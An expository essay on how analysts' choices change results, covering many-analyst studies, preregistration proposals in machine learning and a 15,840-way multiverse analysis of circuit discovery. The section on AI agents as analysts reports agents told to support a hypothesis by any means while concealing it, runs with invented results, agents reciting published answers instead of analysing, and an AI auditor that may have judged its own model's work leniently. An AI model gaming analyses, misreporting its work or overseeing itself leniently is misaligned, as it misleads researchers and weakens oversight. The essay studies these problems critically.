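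The most extreme eucalyptus results, three large negative outliers, came from teams that had excluded most of the data, leaving 117, 90 and 18 of the 351 data points. In the blue tit data, the largest and smallest effects both came from a single analyst, who had fitted the same model twice, once for weight and once for leg length. The model included both the number of chicks just after the researchers had moved them and the number at day 14. These counts were so strongly correlated (0.89) that the model could hardly separate their effects. In one version the first count had a strong positive effect and the second a negative one, and in the other the signs were reversed.

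Gould and colleagues estimated how much the effects varied beyond what sampling error would normally produce. This variance was 0.08 for the blue tits and 0.27 for the eucalyptus, compared with a median of 0.105 in 31 recent meta-analyses, which combine separate studies with separate data. The choice of analysis alone can therefore produce about as much variation as ecologists see between studies. When Gould and colleagues removed the two highest and two lowest effects from each set, the blue tit variance barely changed, but the eucalyptus variance fell to 0.01. The remaining eucalyptus effects varied about as much as sampling error would produce if each team had surveyed its own plots.

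The registered plan also included tests of factors that might explain why some results were far from the average. About four volunteer reviewers rated each analysis from 0 to 100 after reading its methods but not its results. These ratings did not predict how far an analysis's result was from the average. Teams that adjusted for an unusual set of variables also got results no further from the average than teams that adjusted for the common ones.

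The finding about ratings is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ratings that inconsistent could not have identified the bad analyses even if bad analyses had caused all the variation. Reviewers also passed some analyses that looked flawed to Gould and colleagues.

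Gould and colleagues marked every departure from their plan in a box beside the text. They had planned to analyse the reviewers' first ratings as well as the revised ones, but had overwritten the first ratings with the revised ones. They simplified some of their registered statistical models because the models were too complex for the data. They also labelled the checks on outliers and on the reviewers' agreement as unregistered.

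### A hundred published claims

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They did not hand-pick a dataset that gives analysts unusually many choices, as organisers who want to show that results vary between analysts might. With a large group of collaborators, they gave one claim from each study, along with the article and the original data, to at least five analysts. The analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

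Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original authors in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. Effect sizes matched less well. Of those that Aczel and colleagues could compare, 34% fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% fell within 0.20.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion, and for 80, more than half did. If each reanalysis had had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five analysts would have agreed with the original conclusion for only about 22% of the claims, so some claims are much more robust to reanalysis than others. Every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims but fewer than a third of the observational ones, probably because experimenters have already settled many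 questions, such as what to adjust for, by the time they have data.

The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.73 in the original articles. A lucky sample cannot explain the gap, because both groups used the same data. Either the original authors tended to choose analyses that gave larger effects, or journals preferred articles whose analyses happened to give them, or the reanalysts tended to choose analyses that gave smaller effects.

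These figures could be too high or too low. Aczel and colleagues had to leave out studies whose data they could not obtain and studies whose results did not reproduce even with the original method, and these may well have been the fragile ones. The reanalysts could also see the original method, which may have led some of them to make the same choices, while others may have wanted to find something new.

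### Vague questions and poor analyses

Teams may reach different results because they are answering different questions. The blogger tpmorris argues in *Many analyses* that a set of analyses tests the sensitivity of a result only if all of them aim at the same quantity, they could give different answers, and we would be unsure which answer to back if they did. Many-analyst studies do not necessarily meet the first and last conditions.

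The question in the football study could be read in several ways. A team asking whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards for any reason at all should adjust for nothing. If the team is instead asking whether referees punish those players more harshly for the same conduct, it has to adjust for position, because defenders receive more red cards than other players. Two sociologists who reviewed the teams' reports found at least four readings of the question. They chose the one about harsher punishment for the same conduct and ran 486 models with different combinations of reasonable adjustments. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

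This is strong evidence that vagueness caused much of the spread in the football estimates, though the sociologists had also chosen which models counted as reasonable, and a stricter choice will always give a narrower range. The conclusions, however, varied as much as before. All 486 models put the odds ratio above 1, but only 68% of them were statistically significant, almost the same share as among the original teams (20 of 29). When estimates lie near the significance threshold, tiny differences between models determine whether each result is significant. The sociologists added that the models could agree and still be wrong, because an unmeasured factor only weakly related to skin tone and red cards could account for the effect, and all 486 models would have missed it.

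Huntington-Klein, Portner and their collaborators (2025) tested the objection directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. In three rounds, they had 146 teams estimate how much a US immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, changed the chance that eligible people worked full-time. In the first round, the teams could design the study as they liked. In the second, the organisers specified which people to compare, and in the third they also supplied data they had already cleaned.

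| | Spread of estimates (percentage points) | Spread of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of design | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| Design specified | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| Design specified and data cleaned | 2.4 | about 0 |

The spread here is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results. The spread grew slightly in the second round, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions properly. It should have shrunk if vagueness were the main problem. It was smallest in the third round, although the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant. Even with one design and one cleaned dataset, the middle half of the estimates covered 2.4 percentage points.

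A more precise question therefore helps, but the football result doesn't apply everywhere. Written instructions are also not enough if teams apply them differently. Data cleaning deserves more attention than preregistered plans usually give it.

Gould and colleagues accept that their questions were loose, but they wrote them to be about as specific as the questions ecologists normally ask. They doubt that narrower questions would solve the problem, because other researchers would soon group the narrow answers under a broad heading. That seems right for a reader who wants to know whether grass harms seedlings, but someone designing a single test still has reason to state exactly which quantity it will estimate.

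The other objection is that some of the analyses were bad. The eucalyptus outliers support this. When Gould and colleagues dropped every team that had received at least one "unpublishable" rating, the eucalyptus variance fell from 0.27 to 0.01, apparently because this removed the largest outlier. But the blue tit variance stayed at 0.08. Including only teams with at least one member who claimed high proficiency in statistics did not reduce the variance for either dataset. The blue tit variance was 0.09, and the eucalyptus variance rose to 0.58, so the largest outlier evidently came from one of those teams.

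The other studies also found little evidence that differences in expertise or quality explain the disagreement. Aczel and colleagues found no clear link between an analyst's expertise and agreement with the original result, and the highest-rated analyses agreed with that result slightly less often than those with middling ratings. Huntington-Klein and Portner randomly assigned some teams to peer review and found that neither the review nor the researchers' experience affected the estimates. Most of these measures of quality are crude, and nearly all the reanalysts in Aczel's project rated themselves as experienced. Still, bad analyses seem to explain extreme results better than they explain disagreement among the less extreme ones.

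### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies take months or years to organise, and few datasets will ever get one. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human analysts with AI agents that wrote and ran their own code. The agents analysed the football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. For each dataset, every agent received the same data, the same hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, so a vague definition could not explain the differences in their results.

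The agents ran on four models released in 2025, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen. Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five personas. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one as probably true. A fourth asked for the most favourable analysis the agent could defend. The fifth told the agent to support the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this purpose in its report. A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong target or other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

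The agents disagreed much as people do. On the voter survey, even the runs that passed the audit gave effects in both directions. Results depended on the persona and on the choice of model, especially for the football and programming data. Agents with the fifth prompt, which had them actively search for support, declared the hypothesis supported more often than the sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was probably true or false made a modest difference. Silberzahn and colleagues had similarly found that analysts' prior beliefs had little to do with their results.

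The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the fifth prompt, compared with 23% of the neutral ones, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four analyst models, and it rejected its own runs least often (18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others). Bertran and colleagues' figures cannot show whether this is because Sonnet was the best analyst of the four or because it was lenient towards work that resembled its own.

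AI analysts allow experiments that were impractical with people. Bertran and colleagues could assign personas at random and so measure how a motive affects a conclusion, whereas organisers of human studies can only ask analysts what they believed beforehand. They also gave agents the written method of one of the original football teams and let them fill in whatever it left out. The estimates clustered around that team's own result, so the unstated choices made little difference. Researchers could run the same test on a draft plan before registering it, using simulated data or data they have already explored. If the agents' answers vary widely, the plan leaves open a decision that affects the result.

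However, thousands of runs don't amount to thousands of independent opinions, because agents built on the same few models may share blind spots, favour the same conventions and miss things that an ornithologist would know about blue tits. Nobody has yet established how much their range of analyses overlaps with that of human analysts. In pilot runs, some agents recited the published football result from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. People still have to decide which analyses are reasonable, and rerunning analyses on one dataset cannot replace collecting new data.

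Fast, automated analysis also weakens preregistration when the data already exist. An author can have an AI agent try a thousand analyses overnight, pick the best one and register it the next morning. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and to report the whole distribution of results. This would help readers when authors are honest, but the only firm protection against dishonest authors is data that nobody could have analysed before the plan was filed.

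### What a registered path leaves open

If a team had preregistered one of the 79 eucalyptus analyses and followed it exactly, the spread in the table suggests it would have had a 19% chance of reporting that grass significantly reduces the number of seedlings, a 14% chance of reporting a significant increase, and a 67% chance of finding neither. Two teams could have followed their plans exactly and still published registered reports with opposite conclusions about the same plots.

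Preregistration would still have been useful. Without it, a team that hoped for a negative effect could have tried three of the 79 analyses at random and reported one that found it, which would have raised the team's chance of success from 19% to about 47%. Preregistration stops a team from choosing an analysis for its result, but it can't show that another reasonable analysis would give the same result.

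Aczel and colleagues expect that universal preregistration would shrink the gap between original effects and the smaller ones that reanalysts find, because authors could no longer choose an analysis for its favorable result. But they expect it to do little about disagreement between analysts, because registering one analysis does not make it better justified than the alternatives. They have not tested either prediction, though the second follows almost directly from what a plan is. Replication has a similar limit, because replicators normally repeat the original analysis on new data. Replication is more informative when researchers also run the rival analyses. If one analysis finds the effect in every new sample and another never does, the difference reflects something about the phenomenon or its measurement that researchers can try to explain.

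Authors can also register several analysis paths. In a multiverse analysis, they list the defensible options for each choice and run every combination. The sociologists did this with their 486 football models, and interpretability researchers have since analysed one circuit-discovery task in 15,840 ways. The list belongs in the plan because a team that writes it after seeing the results can tailor it to those results. Deciding how many options to list takes judgement, since with too few the team may miss an important choice, and with too many it will run analyses that nobody should run, like the eucalyptus model with 18 data points.

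The plan also has to define agreement in advance. All 486 models for the claim about referees point in the same direction, but about a third are not statistically significant, so the claim passes if the rule requires only a shared direction and fails if it requires every model to be significant.

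## Proposals to preregister machine-learning research

### Papers accepted without results

Machine-learning researchers began trying preregistration in 2019, six years after the first psychology journals offered registered reports. Psychologists mainly wanted to stop false positives, while the organisers of the first machine-learning trials worried more about benchmarks, the standard public tasks on which researchers compare their systems' scores. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that the race for the best score rewards small improvements more than understanding. Authors leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures.

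A small trial at a computer-vision conference in 2019 led to a full pilot in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors submitted an argument for their idea and a protocol for testing it, and ran the experiments only after their paper was accepted. The organisers called this preregistration, but psychologists would call it a registered report, because reviewers accepted the plan before the experiments were run.

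PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), the proceedings of the pilot, contains 23 papers. The organisers' website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals for the 2021 workshop, but the dblp bibliography's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three completed papers. One of the seven missing proposals was about evaluating methods that rank a model's inputs by importance, a topic close to interpretability. Its authors may have abandoned it, missed the deadline or published it elsewhere. Psychology's guidelines require a public notice when authors withdraw a registered report. The 2021 proceedings contain no such notices, so readers cannot tell whether any of the seven ended in a null result.

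The organisers also relaxed the second review. In psychology, Stage 2 reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, but reviewers at the 2021 workshop had to establish that the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the experiments. Stage 1 reviewers had one week instead of several months.

According to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), the 2021 workshop opened with a talk that summarised the positive and negative results of earlier papers. The lists of papers are not sorted by outcome, so they do not show whether null results were more common in these papers than in ordinary articles, as they were in psychology.

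### Plans for language research and for prediction

Psychology's preregistration forms cover participants and experimental conditions, which many machine-learning studies don't have. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) wrote a set of questions for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. Their questions cover the model's architecture, its parameter settings, the reasons for choosing a dataset, and how the researchers will divide it into parts for training, tuning and testing.

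One proposal includes separate questions for error analysis, in which people read a system's mistakes and sort them into types. Researchers should say beforehand which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs, how many judges will read them, and whether the categories are fixed. These questions would suit interpretability, because labelling a feature is a similar task. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate a feature most strongly may label it "disappointment", while one who samples from the whole range of activations may find no clear pattern.

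Predictive modeling is hard to preregister because researchers settle many details of a model only while building it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes preregistering in two stages. Before training anything, researchers write down the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the metric, the baselines and how they will set aside test data. They may already have checked the data for missing values, but they must not have examined how the inputs relate to the outcome. They then train and tune as they like. Before using the test data, they record the final model and any changes to the first-stage plan.

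The first part matters because the definition of the problem can determine the result. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social-media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, while one that predicts the number of reposts explains about 35% of the variance. Someone who tried both could publish the first as a success and leave out the second, without misusing the test data.

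Six doctoral students tried the preregistration form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Five of them saw benefits in it. One kept to the registered method for filling in missing values despite later preferring another. But when Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, which the form is meant to prevent. The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers often had to remind students to commit to a choice. It suggests that people can use the form, but not that they will understand it without training.

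This kind of plan needs a trustworthy date but no reviewers, and Hofman and colleagues suggest saving it in the project's code repository. Further automation can fail, as in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which describes a script that was supposed to enforce the project's preregistration but apparently never ran.

### Registered reports in software engineering

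The most durable of these schemes comes from software engineering, a field that studies programmers and their tools, many of which now use machine learning. *Registered reports in software engineering* (Ernst and Baldassarre, 2023) describes how three conferences adopted registered reports from 2020 onward. A conference reviews the plan, and the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* reviews and publishes the finished study. This gives researchers time to run the study between the two rounds of review. Most computer scientists publish at annual conferences, where a single deadline doesn't leave enough time for that.

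| Year of plan | Plans accepted | Results submitted | Published by late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 2021 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The later groups had not had long to finish, and Ernst and Baldassarre warn that their records may be incomplete. But seven of the ten plans from 2020 had led to submitted results within about two years, a much higher rate than the NeurIPS workshop's three in ten. Researchers may be more motivated to finish for a journal article than for a paper in a workshop's proceedings.

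In a survey after the first round, 25 people responded, and all the participants among them said they would submit to such a track again. Six respondents were uncomfortable with letting acceptance of a plan lead to a journal article, and most felt that four pages left too little room for detail. Researchers deviated from their plans in ways familiar to psychologists, such as recruiting fewer participants than planned or finding that a concept like productivity was hard to measure as intended. If reviewers did not accept the justification for a deviation, the paper went through ordinary review.

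One of the three, the International Conference on Software Maintenance and Evolution (ICSME), ran its track again in 2026, although it was still finalising that year's agreement with the journal when it invited submissions. ICSME's *Call for Registrations* (2026) required authors to submit a six-page plan in May, post the accepted version publicly in June and submit the full study by September 2027. The final paper must include a section documenting every deviation from the plan.

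Psychology's guidelines normally keep exploratory analyses out of the plan. ICSME's main change to the psychological form is to accept plans for exploratory studies, but it offers them only "continuity acceptance", which means that reviewers consider the question relevant and the initial methods suitable, and that the organisers will try to assign the same reviewers to the finished paper. Only confirmatory studies can get in-principle acceptance. The organisers give the example of a new AI method for finding security flaws. If the method fails, they want to know why, and reviewers cannot judge that explanation before it is written.

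### Cheap experiments and shared test data

The date on a machine-learning researcher's plan does not show that the result was still unknown, because the researcher can often run the whole experiment before registering. Psychologists usually have no data when they register a plan, since collecting them takes months.

The test data are also usually public, and hundreds of groups use them. Suppose a researcher builds 20 variants of a system, each of which would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is about 1.3 percentage points. If the variants make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 82.4% on average, so selection alone produces an apparent improvement of 2.4 points. Real variants share many mistakes, which reduces this gain, but a field may try thousands of variants on one benchmark,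 which increases it.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The supporter suggests registering plans before anyone collects the data. The sceptic replies that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and that few NLP papers introduce new data. The supporter sees this as a reason to make more test sets. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest following a positive result with a registered test on newly collected data, or registering only the human evaluation of outputs.

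Researchers who experiment on language models can also get untouched data by waiting for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the prompts, settings and analysis now and running the test on a future release. A prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails on another, so a result obtained by adjusting prompts until they worked will often disappear on the new model. Researchers have to specify in the plan which future models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the rule to any new release. This is difficult because companies keep adding and retiring model families.

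Testing preregistered predictions on a later model suits claims about language models in general better than claims about a single feature. A feature belongs to a dictionary trained on one model, and the feature with the same number in the next model's dictionary usually represents something else. Researchers would have to register a procedure for finding the feature's counterpart, and a failed prediction could mean that the procedure was poor rather than that the claim was false. If the claim concerns only the original model, testing it on new prompts is more direct.

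Benchmarks already impose some discipline. They fix the task, data and metric before a researcher starts, and some organisers keep the test answers secret. Hofman and colleagues accept that this leaves researchers fewer choices than they would have in, for example, a study of whether depression is predictable, where they must first decide what counts as depression. They expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to get. Companies that test their models on new data every day will probably discover overfitting anyway.

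Interpretability researchers get less of this protection. SAEBench and similar suites compare whole autoencoders on fixed tasks, but no benchmark determines which feature a researcher writes about, what label it gets or which prompts are used to test it.

### Would registration favour safe research?

The sceptic in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues fears that preregistration would push researchers towards questions with predictable answers. An example of a less predictable finding comes from a 2019 study of a multilingual version of BERT, which found that the model could transfer what it learned from one language to another, and did so best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known in advance to examine structural similarity. The supporter answers that such work is exploratory and needs no registration. The sceptic replies that if registered papers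 look more trustworthy, supervisors will steer students towards them, an outcome the supporter would welcome.

In psychology, reviewers did not rate registered reports as clearly less novel than other papers, which is somewhat reassuring. But those ratings compare finished papers, so they don't show which projects people never started. ICSME's rules also lend the sceptic some support, because authors need a hypothesis to get a firm promise of publication.

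The sceptic's argument about negative results is specific to machine learning. A researcher can show that a technique helps with some task by finding one version that works, but showing that it doesn't help would require ruling out every version, model and dataset. A null result from a single registered experiment would therefore be worth little, and journals would have a good reason to publish few such results. This argument holds for claims that some version of a technique works, but not for narrower claims. If a plan names one feature, one model and one intervention, a null result has the same scope as a positive one, provided that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

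Søgaard and colleagues also worry that researchers will register ideas merely to claim them, which could discourage others from working on them. Authors can keep a plan private until they publish, but then other groups can't see it and avoid duplicating the work. Ernst and Baldassarre had heard a related fear, that rivals would copy registered protocols, but report that it had not come true. Another worry is that researchers who have publicly defended a hypothesis will become attached to it and look harder for support. That is plausible for ordinary preregistration, but it should be less of a problem in a registered report, because the authors don't need a positive result to publish.

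Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring peer-reviewed registration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medicine and law. Authors could still relabel a study as exploratory if their plans changed. They argue that mistakes in other areas do little harm because researchers share their work openly and correct it quickly. Such correction depends on someone repeating the work. In interpretability, anyone can download many of the models, but rerunning a study can also mean training a new autoencoder and redoing the labels. Even under this limited proposal, a claim that a feature in a medical model predicts disease would need a registered plan if doctors were likely to rely on it.

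### Is interpretability too young to preregister?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues raise a broader objection to their own proposal. Much of NLP consists of observed effects nobody can explain, so one might reasonably develop theories before running confirmatory tests. The objection is stronger for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about whether features are the right units to study.

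In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Olah and Jermyn (2024) explain why a young field might need to work differently from a mature one. Researchers in a mature science can often design an experiment to decide between two known theories. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed the possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, and no test between the listed options could have revealed the omission. Researchers in that position need rich observations, and a single number discards most of what they might notice. They may also carefully measure the wrong thing. Anthropic researchers once tried a new way of training autoencoders that looked promising on summary statistics, and they discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they read through the features.

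Olah and Jermyn propose a different standard for qualitative findings, which they call the signal of structure. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had first examined hundreds of dull specimens and not reported them. If chance would produce a pattern once in 10²⁰ tries, a search through a million candidates has about a one in 10¹⁴ chance of finding it by luck. Preregistration would add almost nothing for findings this striking.

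Few labelled features are so striking. The label "disappointment" rests on a correlation and a reading of some examples, and the best of 10,000 useless features can produce a respectable correlation. Even an unmistakable pattern may come from something other than the network's training. Olah and Jermyn note that maps highlighting the parts of an image a model supposedly relied on can look richly structured because they mostly reproduce the image. The random networks in the dead-salmon studies raised the same problem with text. Olah and Jermyn also say it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and when they mention significance tests, they hope the hypothesis was preregistered.

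A field's immaturity can be a reason to preregister more, because researchers in young fields have a lot of freedom in their designs, definitions and analyses. Gundersen, in a column for *AI Magazine*, cites John Ioannidis's argument that findings are less likely to be true where researchers have more of this freedom.

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers register a single late claim instead of the whole project. Suppose the researcher in the film-review example spends six months trying layers and autoencoders, drops two metrics and rewrites the label four times. A plan filed on the first day could not have anticipated these changes and would have needed a long list of deviations. By the end, however, the researcher claims in a draft paper that setting one feature to zero makes the model less likely to call a review negative. This hypothesis specifies a feature, an intervention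 and a direction of effect. Registering it takes a few pages and a set of reviews that nobody has used, and does not require changes to the earlier exploration.

One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial worried that the preregistration form would have ruled out an earlier project that led to important insights about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The student then realised, unprompted, that the project had been exploratory and did not need a plan.

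In a 2026 online exchange about a new journal for AI alignment research, participants who disagreed about preregistration came close to agreeing that it is useful for some kinds of research. One asked whether the journal would accept papers on the basis of their experimental design. One of the journal's planners thought this a low priority because the journal would publish mostly conceptual work. Another participant saw some value in registered reports for expensive computational experiments, and mentioned suspicions that both AI developers and safety researchers report selectively. A respondent objected that only compulsory preregistration would stop selective reporting, that authors could avoid it by going to another journal, and that it was too cumbersome for exploratory science, but made exceptions for the later stages of work such as medical trials and for contentious questions that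 need a decisive experiment. Expensive experiments are also good candidates because the authors are less likely to have run them secretly beforehand, and because reviewers can catch a mistake before anyone pays for the computing.

Registering a prediction late in a project does not address Olah and Jermyn's warning about bad metrics. A researcher might register the prediction that removing a feature will lower the probability of the word "negative", and then find that removing it makes the model less certain about every word. The prediction would come true even though the claim about the feature was wrong. Before registering, the researcher therefore has to do the qualitative work and look at enough of the model's output to know what the number measures.

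### Where the venues stand

Gundersen checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share both code and data, but none offered registered reports. Gundersen ends the column by suggesting that someone submit the first registered report in AI and asking where they could send it. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues still did not require preregistration as of October 2025, and calls a mandate viable only if venues and reviewers agree to it.

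*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends that venues at least have all authors say whether they preregistered and, if not, justify that choice. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors tried. For an exploratory interpretability paper, "we were exploring" should be enough justification, as long as the abstract doesn't present the findings as confirmed.

NeurIPS has taken a different approach by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running outlet for studies that repeat earlier work, an official track at its December 2026 conference in Sydney. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites studies of claims published at leading venues since 2025, whether they confirm the claims, partially replicate them or fail to replicate them. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning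 Research*.

The track gives researchers a place to publish negative results, which was one of the aims of the 2020 workshop. However, the journal's reviewers see the study only after it is finished, with its results, so they cannot improve the design beforehand, and the authors begin without a promise of publication. A team could try to reproduce five papers, write up only the one attempt that failed, and still meet the track's requirements. Reproduction studies would be among the easiest to register, because the original paper already states the claim and most of the method.

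## One circuit-discovery task analysed 15,840 ways

Three groups of interpretability researchers examined the same kind of small neural network, trained on the same task, and each group explained it differently. Together, their work was close to an unplanned many-analyst study. A preregistered study from August 2026 measured how often such disagreement arises when only the analysis changes, by running one standard circuit search in thousands of ways.

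### Three explanations of a small network

The network learns to combine two rearrangements into one. For example, swapping the first two of five cards and then reversing the row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to identify. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs (ordered pairs of rearrangements), and researchers can check the network on all of them.

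Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement *a* as a square grid of numbers, ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the grids for its two inputs, *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

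score(*c*) = tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the grid's diagonal. The correct answer gets the highest score. Two sets of grids explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual output scores. Removing the parts of the network that the account relies on destroyed the network's performance, while removing the parts it treats as noise did no harm.

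Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the signals entering almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and that the signal was the same for all the rearrangements in certain families, called cosets. One such family contains every rearrangement that puts card 5 first. On their account, an active neuron rules out a statement such as "card 5 ends up first", and 25 such statements, one for each card and position, are enough to identify the answer. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case.

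Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups were partly right, because the neurons had both of the properties described in the earlier papers. But Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how the network would carry out the multiplication, and Stander and colleagues had not explained how the neurons' values combine to favour the right answer over all the others. Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account that includes both properties.

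The first two accounts were hard to compare because each group's evidence was also consistent with the other account. For example, the output scores expected from matrix multiplication also appear if the network counts shared cosets. Stander and colleagues had also intervened on the network. As they expected, accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the sign of both inputs' signals and fell to 0% when they reversed only one. But Wu and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe.

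Wu and colleagues therefore tested both explanations the same way. They turned each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. They reasoned that a better explanation should give a higher guarantee in less time. Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. Their own account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, in about a third of the time that checking every input took. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because Wu and colleagues also wrote the program for the coset account, and they concede that its guarantees may have been too low.

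In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this episode to argue that outsiders such as hospitals and regulators cannot tell which interpretability findings to trust. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that do not fit into a paper. Auditors would follow guidelines based on what researchers learn there, and would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The paper does not estimate how many findings would fail an audit.

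### A grid of published choices

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives such an estimate for one type of finding. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to file descriptions of how those systems work. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible descriptions.

The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence. In the example from Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers looking for circuits have studied this task more than almost any other.

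GPT-2 small has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections. To find a circuit, an analyst estimates how much the output would change if each connection carried a different signal, then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects. Mahale identified seven choices in this procedure and took every option for each choice from published work.

| Choice | Options | Flip rate after fixing this choice |
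|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed signal | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to score connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the sentence | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Five of the seven replacement methods use an altered sentence, and there are four ways to alter it. With the other two methods, that makes 22 options. The full grid has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven scoring quantities did not work, and dropping it left 15,840.

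A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). One possible claim is that the behaviour depends on a sparse circuit, mainly in the late layers. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because the model's inconsistency would have added to the disagreement.

The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims:

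F = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that led to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. Suppose ten specifications lead to five "early" claims, three "late" and two "middle". The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90. This means that about 69% of pairs of specifications lead to different claims, even though half of the specifications lead to the same one.

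### Early layers or late layers

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a claim. The flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible claims, the maximum is about 89%, which would require all nine to be equally common. The most common claim, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the 7,561 specifications. The next most common, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%.

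Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if enough of the defensible specifications support it, and registered three possible thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. No version of the claim reached 80%. The most successful version, a simple two-way claim about which part of the input mattered, had the support of 72.9% of the specifications.

No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. Standardising the metric reduced it the most but still left a flip rate of 59.4%. The choices that most affect the circuits also differ from those that most affect the claims. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size to the replacement method combined with the way of altering the sentence, and only 0.7% to the metric. Standardising the choices with the largest effect on the circuits would therefore leave the claims almost as unstable as before.

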